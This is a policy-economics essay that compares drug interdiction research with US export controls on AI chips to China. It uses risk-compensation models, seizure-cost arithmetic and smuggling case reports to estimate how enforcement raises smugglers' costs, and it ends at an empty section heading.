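# What drug interdiction research predicts about AI chip export controls

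## What drug interdiction and chip export controls try to do

Drug interdiction means stopping illegal drugs between producer and market by seizing shipments or blocking routes. Governments have done this for decades, and economists and criminologists have studied the results closely. Export controls on AI chips are much newer. AI chips are processors for training and running AI models, usually sold in servers of eight. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence to send the most capable chips to China. Smugglers take them there anyway. Critics conclude that the chip controls will fail as drug interdiction failed, and defenders reply that chips are nothing like drugs. Both arguments depend on how the two illegal trades work, so it helps to start with the people who handle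 the goods.

### From coca field to street corner

In the cocaine trade, for example, farmers in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia grow coca, and processors there turn the leaf into cocaine. Smugglers carry it through the "transit zone" between South America and the United States and then over the border. Wholesalers divide it into smaller and smaller lots, and street dealers sell it in amounts of a gram or less.

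Governments act against drugs at every stage of supply. Source control targets production by spraying or uprooting crops, destroying laboratories, and limiting the chemicals used to make drugs. Interdiction, in the strict sense, targets shipments in the transit zone and at the border. Domestic enforcement targets dealers inside the country through arrest and imprisonment. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) puts US government spending on drug control at about $40 billion a year in the late 2000s, roughly three quarters of it for enforcement. The United States spends the most on enforcement against domestic dealers, less on interdiction, and the least on source control.

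That paper's most important finding for the comparison with chips is that a drug's price in its source country is only 1–2 percent of its retail price in a rich country. Nearly all the rest is payment to people further down the chain for the risks they run, and a street dealer spreads the risk of prison over far fewer grams than a smuggler does.

### From chip design to data centre

The chip supply chain begins with a designer, most often Nvidia, which sends its design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the leading AI chips, the foundry is almost always TSMC in Taiwan, which uses lithography machines (the tools that print circuits on silicon) from the Dutch firm ASML. Server makers such as Super Micro then build the chips into servers, and distributors sell the servers on. The servers end up in a data centre, whose owner may use the chips or rent them out over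 a network. Renting chips located abroad, without importing them, is called remote access.

Diversion means sending lawfully bought chips on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. It happens late in the chain, and every step is lawful until someone lies about where a server is going. In *AI Chip Smuggling*, Kozlowskyj (2026) points out that most US chip companies produce in Taiwan and ship through several intermediaries in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, each of which adds a chance of diversion. In the largest case Kozlowskyj describes, US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro of sending servers to China through such intermediaries, using false documents and dummy machines to deceive auditors.

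### The chip controls since October 2022

BIS issued the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, whose slower links between chips kept them under the limits. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those versions and extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might reach China. The controls are still based on these two rules, though BIS has amended them repeatedly.

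Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 in China. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, so sales could resume. The licence requirement remained in place, though accounts often say the government lifted it.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, as a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but then left most of it formally in place for eighteen months.

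The H200 is a far stronger chip than the H20 and one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. In December 2025 the government announced that it would allow H200 sales to China, and in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law. Officials now judge applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal, and a 25 percent tariff applies to the chips. The policy still stands, but few chips seem to be sold under it. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, refers to documents in which the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies.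 Both reports can be true, because approved sales don't always lead to deliveries.

The newest rule deals with remote access. BIS announced it on 15 November 2026, filed it on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. BIS (2026) gave as its purpose that nobody should be able to get round the limits on shipments by renting computing power in third countries. The agency added, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms:

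- An exporter needs a licence for chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI computing power, scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s, which is 95 servers of eight.
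- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, which runs to 17 February 2027.
- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers.

The same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds exporters while BIS is taking comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027.

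The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some means of checking where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to send the bill to the full House, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Kozlowskyj's summary incorrectly describes this as approval by Congress, though the text later mentions a full House vote still to come. In May, the Congressional Budget Office was still estimating the cost of the committee's version in *H.R. 3447, as ordered reported by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2026).

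By July, members of Congress were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package on 3 December, which Faisal describes as the last approval the sponsors needed. None of the three bills was law as of 5 December 2026. Even if the Chip Security Act passes, the committee version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose its requirement, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It also lets the department choose the method, which could be a location signal from the chip or only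 a periodic audit.

### Supply, demand and elasticity

Whether rules like these can work depends partly on how price and quantity change when a government makes a good harder to deliver. Supply is the amount sellers will deliver at each price, and demand is the amount buyers will take at each price. Enforcement against sellers reduces supply. Smugglers and dealers who face seizures and prison charge more per unit, so the price rises and buyers take less. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent.

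Suppose buyers take 1,000 units a month at $100 each, and enforcement adds $10 to the cost of delivering a unit. If sellers compete, the price rises by about 10 percent, to $110. With a demand elasticity of −0.5, buyers cut their purchases by 5 percent, to 950 units, but their total spending rises from $100,000 to $104,500. With an elasticity of −1.5, the same enforcement cuts purchases three times as much, by 15 percent to 850 units, and spending falls to $93,500.

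The same arithmetic explains why source control does so little to reduce drug use. Caulkins and Reuter imagine that crop eradication and similar programmes multiply the price in the source country by five, which would be an extraordinary success. Because that price is only 1–2 percent of the retail price, users would pay 4–8 percent more if traffickers passed on exactly the extra dollars. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, use would fall by 2–4 percent.

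### Two different aims

Drug enforcement tries to reduce drug use by making drugs more expensive and harder to get. Some governments, including those of Australia and the Netherlands, put more weight on the harm drugs do than on the number of users, but both approaches aim to change what people consume.

Chip controls instead aim to limit China-based companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier AI models, both civilian and military, according to Morrison Foerster. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which is critical of the policy, describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and gaining time for the United States. The relevant measures are therefore a rival's total computing power and the date by which the rival has it. People in the field express that total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same power.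 The total includes chips that Chinese firms buy lawfully, smuggle in, rent abroad or make at home.

Export controls can keep out most chips even when there is a busy grey market (the trade inside China in chips exported in breach of US law). Suppose Chinese firms would buy a million AI chips a year with no controls, and smugglers bring in 150,000 under the controls. Reporters could find dealers and price lists, but the controls would still have kept out 85 percent of the chips, before counting whatever Chinese manufacturers supply in their place. Higher prices also reduce how many chips firms can buy, even when nobody stops a shipment. A firm with a fixed hardware budget that pays 50 percent above the US price gets about two thirds of the chips it wanted (1 ÷ 1.5), and a drug policy that cut consumption by a third would be considered a major success.

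Chip export controls can fail even if only a small percentage of chips leak, because a single large cluster in the wrong hands might be exactly what the controls are meant to prevent. An extra gram reaching a drug user, by contrast, matters little to national policy.

### The argument from analogy

There appears to be no published study that applies drug enforcement research to AI chips at length. Published comparisons tend to use other goods. Chatham House likens chip smuggling to the trade in spyware, where brokers and resellers have kept the business growing in spite of export controls. Commentary on trade policy also brings up American alcohol Prohibition, which left people's wish to drink intact and handed the business to organised crime. The drug version is more a common intuition than a worked-out position, so any prediction from it is an inference. Spelled out, it goes like this:

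1. Enforcement against drug supply achieved little at the margin: adding more of it did little further to reduce use.
2. The reason is that drugs are cheap to replace, producers and routes are many, and buyers can switch to something else.
3. AI chips, too, are cheap to replace, have many producers and routes, and have substitutes.
4. So chip controls will achieve little.

The claim about the drug record is well supported, but it applies only at the margin. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison in the United States was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, while the price of cocaine was only a quarter of what it had been. Their finding is about adding police and prison cells to a ban that already exists. They also hold that a modest level of enforcement delivers most of the benefits of prohibition, and that enforcement may have kept some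 new drugs from ever finding a mass market, though they concede that this is hard to test. By analogy, the hundredth export investigator may accomplish much less than each of the first ten. This doesn't show that chip controls achieve little, though people who make the analogy tend to draw that conclusion.

The explanation also has decent evidence behind it. When one country's production falls, farmers and criminals elsewhere produce more, and large swings in Peruvian coca prices have had little or no visible effect on the price of crack in Los Angeles. But Caulkins and Reuter regard their standard account of enforcement and price as incomplete, and part of the trouble may have been how quickly the cocaine market outgrew the police in the early 1980s. If so, the growth of the chip trade matters as much as the nature of the chips.

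Chips resemble drugs only in part. Smuggling routes are plentiful, as BIS in effect conceded when it cited the risk of diversion in adding five countries to its licence list. Substitution, in which buyers switch to a different product when the one they want becomes scarce or expensive, also happens. Chatham House gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built a highly competitive model without the most advanced chips by using memory and data more cleverly. But chips are expensive to replace. In another case that Kozlowskyj describes, the defendants ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 a server and, at eight chips each, $28,000 a chip. A smuggler loses that money if customs officers seize the load, whereas a cocaine trafficker who loses a load at the start of its journey loses only the 1–2 percent.

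Chatham House makes the critics' case in its most extreme form, concluding that any single point of control will be circumvented. But the same article acknowledges that the controls do seem to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, which is a large concession if the aim is to limit and delay.

### The argument from concentrated production

Defenders of the controls argue that production is easier to restrict for chips than for drugs. Anyone with land in the right climate can grow coca, but only a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries can design and manufacture leading AI chips, and a newcomer would need many years to match them. Those firms are also lawful businesses with a great deal to lose, so Nvidia or TSMC will stop when a government tells them to, whereas a drug laboratory that is shut down is replaced by another. Smugglers can't make up the difference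 by producing more chips themselves. On this view, chips are a chokepoint for every developer of advanced AI, and source control, the weakest part of drug policy, is the strongest part of chip policy.

Chatham House answers that the chokepoint is becoming less important because better algorithms let developers get more out of each chip. American developers benefit too, so this does not by itself close the gap between the two countries. A harder problem is that concentrated production limits how many chips exist, but not where they end up. Suppose the factories make ten million AI chips a year for lawful customers around the world, and a rival needs half a million. Diverting 5 percent of the chips would meet that need without the factories breaking any rules. Congress is now trying to address both diversion and production. The Chip Security Act would track chips after they are sold, and the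 MATCH Act would make it harder for China to build its own chip industry.

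## How seizures and arrests raise a smuggler's costs

Someone who diverts AI chips to China has to buy the servers, set up a company that looks like a lawful customer, write false paperwork and pay for freight. Seizures and arrests add to these costs. To estimate how much they add, drug researchers generally start from the model in Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's 1986 paper "Risks and Prices".

### The risks and prices model

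Reuter and Kleiman's model explains why dealers charge more when they face seizures and prison. A dealer who loses a kilogram to a seizure has to buy another and passes on the cost. The risk of prison raises prices in a similar way. Miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places, and part of a dealer's profit is likewise risk compensation, or payment for the chance of arrest or of injury by other criminals. Caulkins and Reuter, who restated the model in 2010, say that enforcement acts almost like a tax on the trade.

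Reuter and Caulkins, in *Purity, price and production*, a draft paper, list the assumptions behind it:

- People sell drugs mainly for the money.
- Entering the trade takes little skill or capital, and established sellers don't find it worth their while to keep newcomers out.
- People therefore keep entering until dealing pays no better, after allowing for its risks, than the other work open to them.
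- Ordinary production costs are too small to explain the price.

If smugglers compete with one another, their prices should cover only their costs and compensation for risk. The gap between what smugglers charge and the price of lawful shipping then measures that risk. FedEx will carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. A kilogram of cocaine costs less than $1,500 for export from Colombia and about $15,000 once it has landed in Miami, so smugglers charge around $13,500 for the same trip. Caulkins and Reuter attribute the difference to prohibition rather than monopoly profit, because many smugglers compete for the work.

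The same two researchers had already divided up the retail price of cocaine for 1990. The estimates come from Caulkins and Reuter (1998), in *What Price Data Tell Us About Drug Markets*:

| Component | Share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing the drug | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering fees | 2–4% |
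| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

Compensation for the risks of prison and violence makes up 57 percent, and nearly all of the 12 percent for importing is also compensation for risk. Some of the labour cost comes from illegality too. For example, dealers dilute and package drugs by hand because owning a machine for the job would be dangerous.

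These shares are rough. The figure for physical risk rests on data from Washington, DC in the late 1980s, when drug violence was near its peak, and the draft by Reuter and Caulkins puts it at about 40 percent instead of 33. A footnote in the draft shows how such estimates work. Drugs gained about $50 billion a year in value inside the United States, and about 500,000 people were in prison or jail for drug offences. If each of them would have wanted $40,000 in compensation for a year behind bars, the total is 500,000 × $40,000 = $20 billion, or 40 percent of the gain. The estimate is proportional to the $40,000 figure, which nobody can observe directly.

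### Replacing a seized load

Seizures force smugglers to ship more than they deliver. If enforcement seizes a share *s* of everything shipped, a smuggler must ship 1/(1 − *s*) units to deliver one. With a third seized, that means shipping 1.5 kilograms for each kilogram that arrives. If a unit costs *c* to buy, seizures add *c* × *s*/(1 − *s*) to the cost of each unit delivered.

The result depends heavily on *c*, which is about $1,500 for a kilogram of cocaine at the start of its journey. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips costs about $550,000 at the US factory price, according to the Chinese business magazine Caijing's *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300", 2026).

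| Share lost | Shipped per unit delivered | Added cost, kilogram of cocaine | As share of $15,000 landed price | Added cost, B300 server | As share of $550,000 US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | $31 | 0.2% | $11,200 | 2% |
| 10% | 1.11 | $167 | 1.1% | $61,100 | 11% |
| One third | 1.5 | $750 | 5% | $275,000 | 50% |

At any given loss rate, seizures weigh ten times as heavily on servers as on cocaine. This calculation counts only the lost goods. A trafficker who pays a pilot whether or not the plane arrives loses more than the $1,500, so the figures in the cocaine column are somewhat too low. But even a large correction would leave a difference between the two trades.

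This is probably the best reason in drug research to expect interdiction to work better against chips, but it only helps if officials actually seize servers. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) assumed that about 2 percent of smuggled chips (range 0.1 to 12 percent) would go missing on the way, including chips damaged in transit or sold elsewhere. They started from a rule of thumb that about one in ten shipping containers is inspected, then lowered the figure because customs officers in the transit countries aren't trained to tell controlled chips from uncontrolled ones. If 2 percent is about right, these losses cost smugglers about $11,000 on a $550,000 server, which won't deter many of them.

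The formula also gives the loss rate at which a smuggler breaks even. If a server sells in China for *P*, the trade breaks even on the goods alone when *s* = 1 − *c*/*P*. In July 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), a Financial Times investigation, reported a price premium of about 50 percent. At that premium, smugglers could lose a third of their servers (1 − 1/1.5) before losing money. At the prices of five to six times the US level that *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November, they could lose 80 percent or more. For cocaine the figure is 90 percent (1 − 1,500/15,000). Enforcement's advantage against expensive goods therefore shrinks as the price in China rises.

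### Value and weight

Smugglers also care how much value they can fit into a small space. Wu and Olcott describe a unit of eight B200 chips, the B300's predecessor, as about the size of a large suitcase and close to 150 kilograms with its packaging. If a B300 server worth $550,000 weighs about the same, its value is roughly $3,700 per kilogram. That is more than twice the value of cocaine leaving Colombia, but a quarter of cocaine's value in Miami.

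Weight matters a lot in drug smuggling because many of the people involved charge by it. Reuter and Caulkins give the example of a corrupt airport official who takes $5,000 per kilogram, whatever the drug's purity, and say that small-plane pilots also charge by weight. At that rate, the bribe for a packed server weighing 150 kilograms would be $750,000, which is more than the server is worth, so nobody would smuggle servers this way. Smugglers don't have to, because a server is a lawful object that looks much like other electronics and can travel by ordinary air or sea freight with a false description on the customs form. Grunewald and Aird put the shipping cost at 20 to 50 cents a chip and calculate that an Airbus A380 could lift about 550 servers of the earlier H100 generation. At their price of $35,000 per chip, one planeload would be worth about $154 million.

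Cocaine is illegal wherever an officer finds it and can be detected by smell, but officers can identify a smuggled server only from its paperwork or by knowing the model numbers, which can delay enforcement. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on using mobile networks to control where chips operate, notes that in recent US prosecutions investigators pieced the diversions together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. The servers had presumably arrived by then. If most chip enforcement is like this, smugglers seldom have to pay for replacement servers, and enforcement mainly exposes them to the risk of prison.

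### Paying people to risk prison

AI chip smugglers face a real risk of arrest and prosecution. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, allegedly from October 2022 to July 2025. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on an indictment alleging more than $300 million in diverted servers. In Taiwan, Caijing reports, prosecutors in Keelung announced charges against nine people in August over servers that went to mainland China directly or through other countries, including Japan.

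There seems to be no published estimate of how much such arrests would add to the price, but the drug model allows a rough one. Caulkins and Reuter describe a dealer who would accept a prison term for $500,000 and who, facing a 50 percent chance of receiving it, wants an extra $250,000. If the dealer moves 100 kilograms of cocaine at $15,000 each, the $250,000 is 17 percent of the cocaine's $1.5 million value. If someone facing the same risk moves 100 servers at $550,000 each, the $250,000 is less than half a percent of the servers' $55 million value.

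A manager at a server company has more to lose than a drug courier, and might want much more than $500,000. But even $10 million would add only 9 percent to the price. For the risk of prison to account for as large a share of the price of the alleged Earthmade shipments as it did for cocaine in 1990, the people involved would have had to demand 24 percent of $300 million, or $72 million, in compensation.

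Seizures seem to raise a chip smuggler's costs more than arrests do, the reverse of the pattern for cocaine. Cocaine is cheap to replace, but paying people for the risk of smuggling it is expensive. Servers are expensive to replace, and compensation for risk is probably small relative to the value of the load. Arresting chip smugglers long after the servers have arrived therefore probably raises costs less than seizing the servers would have. Arrests may still reduce the number of chips leaving the lawful supply chain if only a few people are in a position to place a large order with Nvidia or a server maker, and fear of prison makes them refuse at any price.

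There are doubts about risk compensation even for drugs. *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (Caulkins and MacCoun, 2003) suggests that dealers may not respond to risk rationally, which might help explain why retail prices fell while enforcement got tougher. People misjudge probabilities and give too little weight to a prison sentence that is years away. Caulkins and Reuter, citing the drug researcher David Boyum, add that drug businesses almost never make an accounting loss. Unlike a shopkeeper who misjudges costs and goes bankrupt, a dealer who underestimates the risk of prison still ends most weeks with cash, and may take a long time to learn that the work isn't worth the risk.

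Chip smugglers are less protected from their mistakes than drug smugglers are. When officials seize ten servers, the smugglers or their backers lose $5.5 million, and the smugglers notice at once. Seizures should therefore affect their behaviour faster than longer sentences do, though nobody appears to have studied this.

### Fraud instead of violence

Chip smuggling seems to have no direct equivalent to physical risk, which is the largest item in the cocaine breakdown at 33 percent. The dangers traders describe to Caijing are fraud and broken contracts. In one case, buyers paid for seven boxes of memory chips worth more than 8 million yuan and never got their money back, because the middleman moved it out of a Hong Kong account and left the territory.

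Sellers also back out when prices rise. One broker gave the magazine an example in which a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, and by the time it arrives servers are selling for 13 million. If the seller pays the contract's 30 percent penalty of 2.1 million yuan and sells to someone else, he comes out 3.9 million yuan ahead (13 − 7 − 2.1). A buyer of ordinary goods could sue for more, but courts may offer little help with smuggled ones.

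Avoiding attention also costs smugglers money, even when officials seize nothing. Server owners can't easily tell customers from competitors or informers, so they deal through chains of brokers, reasoning that each extra layer keeps one more risk away. In a deal for AMD servers stored in Hong Kong, the brokers could not get dollars out of their company's account to pay the seller. A mainland trading company completed the transaction, took over the customs paperwork and transport, and kept a share. Cocaine traffickers pay money launderers for a similar service.

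Reuter and Kleiman's assumption of easy entry fits only one part of this trade, brokering. Caijing found restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauty-salon owners trying to work as brokers, and one broker who had spent nearly two months in the business without closing a sale. Competition has pushed brokers' fees very low, as the model predicts. That broker's backer agreed to pay about $5,000 a server, or 0.9 percent of the US factory price.

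Obtaining the servers abroad is much harder. One supplier told the magazine that orders through what he called regular channels start at 128 machines, or about $70 million at $550,000 each. Buyers of eight or more servers can also expect an inspection by the manufacturer, according to the Taiwanese prosecutors. The few who clear these obstacles have little competition and can charge far more than their costs. Caijing concluded that the big profits go to transit companies outside mainland China, not to individual brokers.

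### From the border to the final buyer

Drug interdiction raises the price of a drug at the border, but researchers disagree about how much of the increase reaches users. In what Caulkins calls the additive model, dealers treat the import price as a raw material cost and raise their own prices by the same dollar amount. In the multiplicative model, they raise their prices by the same percentage as the import price.

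Caulkins and Reuter illustrate the difference using heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. Suppose better interdiction raises the border price by half, to $75,000.

- Additive: the street price rises by the same $25,000, to $525,000, or 5 percent.
- Multiplicative: the street price also rises by half, to $750,000.

The additive model makes interdiction look nearly useless. In a 1988 projection for cocaine and imported marijuana, doubling the import price raised retail prices by only 10 to 20 percent. The multiplicative model assumes that many costs depend on the value of the drugs rather than their weight. For example, a dealer can expect to lose more to employee theft when the stock is more valuable.

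Price data have not settled which model is right. Kilogram and retail prices for cocaine moved in close proportion through the 1980s and early 1990s, as the multiplicative model predicts. But nearly all the movement was downward, and something else, such as the growth of the whole industry, may have lowered both prices. Caulkins and Reuter suspect that the truth lies between the models.

For chips it hardly matters which model is right. Under the additive model, the percentage rise in the final price equals the percentage rise in the border price multiplied by the border price's share of the final price. For heroin that share is 10 percent, so a 50 percent rise at the border raises the final price by 5 percent. For a smuggled server the share is close to 100 percent, because dealers don't dilute servers or split them into smaller amounts, so the final price rises by nearly the same percentage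 as the border price. Wu and Olcott describe units ready to plug into a data centre, which distributors sell to the centre's operator directly or through one more layer of dealers.

Suppose a server costs $700,000 once it is in China, and brokers and delivery add $35,000. If the landed cost rises by half, the buyer pays $1,085,000 under the additive model, where the later costs stay fixed, and $1,102,500 under the multiplicative model, where they rise in proportion. Those are increases of 48 and 50 percent. Real costs after import mix the two, because the broker's fee is flat, while China's 13 percent import VAT and the temptation to break a contract grow with the price.

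The people who handle servers after import also run less legal risk than drug dealers. Lawyers told the Financial Times that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China as long as somebody pays the border tariffs, but Caijing warns that brokers could face charges as accomplices to smuggling. Even so, most of the risk that Americans can impose falls on people outside mainland China, before the servers get there.

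Both pass-through models assume that sellers charge only enough to cover their costs, including compensation for risk. When servers are scarce, sellers can charge whatever buyers will pay, so an extra $61,000 for seizures may come out of their profit. A rise in smuggling costs would then change the price in China only if it led some smugglers to bring in fewer servers.

### How much smuggling a chip should cost

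Grunewald and Aird tried to estimate the smallest markup at which smugglers could break even. They imagined two operations in 2025 that sent chips through countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam.

In one model, smugglers set up many shell companies, each of which poses as a business such as a start-up or an analytics firm and buys about 100 chips a year from a local distributor. The model includes one to four staff in each country, two to ten coordinators in China, offices, legal fees and freight, which together cost $4,700 a chip. That would add 47 percent to the price of an A100, assumed to be $10,000, and 14 percent to the price of an H100, assumed to be $35,000.

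In the other scenario, smugglers run about two cloud companies as fronts. Each buys around 8,000 chips a year directly from Nvidia or a server maker, keeps a fifth to serve genuine customers, and sends the rest to China. A front costs about $2.4 million a year to run, but it moves so many chips that the added cost is only $580 per chip, or 5.7 percent for an A100 and 1.6 percent for an H100.

These figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from $93 to $410,000 a chip for shell companies and from $60 to $10,000 for cloud fronts. Grunewald and Aird say their assumptions rest mostly on intuition. They based the salaries in their estimates on the pay of software engineers in Vietnam, using between half and three times the local rate, and their list of costs has no separate item for the risk of prison.

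The study also seems to leave out the cost of replacing lost chips. Its added cost is the same number of dollars for a $10,000 chip as for a $35,000 one, which would not be the case if it included replacements. At the 2 percent loss the study assumes, replacement costs $35,000 × 0.02/0.98, or about $714 for each H100 delivered, more than the entire $580 added cost for cloud fronts. The omission weakens the study's conclusion that smuggling overhead matters less as chips become more expensive. That is right for offices and salaries, but seizures cost more as the price of the chip goes up.

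These costs can be added up for a B300 server, though the totals are inferences, not forecasts. Cloud fronts would add 8 × $580 = $4,640 in overhead. A 2 percent loss rate would add $11,200, and risk compensation, at the $250,000 per hundred servers used above, would add $2,500. The total would be about $18,300, or 3 percent of the US price. With shell companies instead of cloud fronts, overhead would rise to $37,600 and the total to about $51,300, or 9 percent. If the loss rate also rose to a third, the total would be about $315,000, or 57 percent.

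If Ferreira's quotes are typical, buyers in China were paying a premium of four or five times the US price by late 2026, far more than any of these totals. Grunewald and Aird had allowed for such a gap. They thought break-even prices were likely only if the Chinese state ran the smuggling itself, since independent smugglers would take whatever profit a shortage allowed. In April 2026, Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that a crackdown on smuggling had dried up supply while demand was soaring, and that some server prices had doubled.

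## Drug prices as enforcement grew

Between 1985 and 2005, the price of cocaine in the United States fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, even though a seller's risk of prison plausibly rose more than fivefold. The risks and prices model predicts that cocaine gets more expensive when sellers face more seizures and more prison.

A rough calculation shows how far that is from the prediction. Suppose the 1985 price was 100 and 24 of that compensated dealers for the risk of prison, the same share as in the 1990 breakdown. If the risk rose fivefold and dealers sold the same amounts, that compensation should have risen to 120 and the price to 196. Instead, the price fell to about 25 by 2005. The 24 is probably too high for 1985, before Congress toughened the drug laws. But even if the compensation started at 6, a fivefold increase would bring it to 30, more than the entire 2005 price.

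### The price of a pure gram

Researchers usually adjust drug prices for purity by dividing what the buyer paid by the amount of pure drug in the purchase. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, a gram of powder that is half cocaine and costs $100 has a purity-adjusted price of $200 per gram. The adjustment matters because dealers who run short often dilute the drug without changing the cash price. If that powder were diluted to 25 percent cocaine, the purity-adjusted price would double to $400 per gram, but the buyer would still pay $100.

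*Violence in Illicit Markets* (Prieger and Kulick, 2014) reports that a pure gram of cocaine, bought in small amounts, cost about $450 in 1981 and less than $200 by 1994. Annual federal spending on drug policing, interdiction and intelligence rose almost sevenfold between 1981 and 1998. Other price series show a steeper fall, but they also show the price dropping sharply in the 1980s, moving little in the 1990s, and falling by roughly another quarter between 2000 and 2007.

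Growth in the cocaine market partly explains prices in the early years. The market was growing so fast that a seller may have run less risk in 1985 than in 1981, even though police were making more arrests. Growth can't explain later prices, because the number of chronic cocaine users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, while the number of people locked up for drug offences rose every year.

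Caulkins and Reuter accept that falling demand may explain part of the drop in prices, but they don't think it resolves the puzzle. They also suspect that dealing became less violent as the people in it grew older. The share of people entering cocaine treatment who were under 30 fell from 40 percent in 1992 to 26 percent in 2006. But even if the third of the 1990 price that compensated dealers for physical risk had disappeared, prices would have fallen by only a third, not three quarters. Prison may even have helped keep up the supply of dealers, because people released with a drug record find few legal jobs and go back to selling.

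Economists have built several models in which tougher enforcement makes drugs cheaper. Prieger and Kulick, whose work the tobacco company Altria funded through a contractor, think most of these models are unnecessary. In their version of the standard model, enforcement deters buyers as well as sellers, so demand shrinks and the price can fall while the policy is working. This makes price harder to use as a measure of whether enforcement works. The price of smuggled chips in China would fall if smugglers got better at their work or if Chinese firms lost interest in buying.

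### What a ban does and what more enforcement adds

The fall in price doesn't show that banning cocaine had no effect on what it costs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drug would sell for $5 a gram if it were legal. A government bans it and spends $1 billion a year on enforcement, and the price rises to $100. Later it raises spending to $5 billion, and the price reaches $110. The average effect is (110 − 5) ÷ 5, or $21 a gram for each billion. The marginal effect, meaning what each of the four extra billions added, is (110 − 100) ÷ 4, or $2.50. The ban raised the price a lot even though the extra spending added little, so the average effect is a poor guide to what a sixth billion would add.

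Caulkins and Reuter conclude that illegality plus a modest level of enforcement, roughly that of the United States in 1980, produces most of the effect on price, availability and use. In an established market, enforcement beyond that level adds only a little.

This is probably because many of the costs of illegality begin with the first credible threat of arrest. From then on, sellers have to hide their stock, work by hand and in small lots, and settle disputes without courts. A smuggler who already pays bribes and conceals every load won't change much when the coast guard buys another ship. Nobody has tested it, but Caulkins and Reuter say halving the US interdiction budget might make no difference, because what remained could be enough to keep traffickers taking the same expensive precautions.

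Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed studies of whether increasing the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices at any level of the trade, from the farm to the street. They found few studies, all of which had serious problems and measured enforcement and price in very different ways. There was little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices even at the level the police are targeting, and a modest amount of weak evidence that it doesn't.

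Pollack and Reuter conclude that the research can't show whether a particular increase in enforcement will raise prices. Because governments imprison hundreds of thousands of people partly on the belief that enforcement raises prices, they think some wealthy countries should probably spend less on it at the margin. They make an exception for new drug markets, which researchers have hardly studied and where early enforcement may work better.

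The agnosticism seems right to me only in part of its range, because the studies could be missing a real effect.

Governments tend to add police where drugs are already cheap and plentiful, so heavy enforcement and low prices can occur together even if enforcement raises prices. To measure enforcement's effect on prices, researchers need changes in enforcement that are unrelated to market conditions. Mejia (2014) points out in *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, a published comment on the review, that such changes are rare. Mejia still expects the effects to be small, because traffickers adapt. Coca farmers spray molasses on their plants to keep herbicide out of the leaves, and smugglers have used catapults to throw sacks of drugs over the Mexican border.

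### The dispute over interdiction spending

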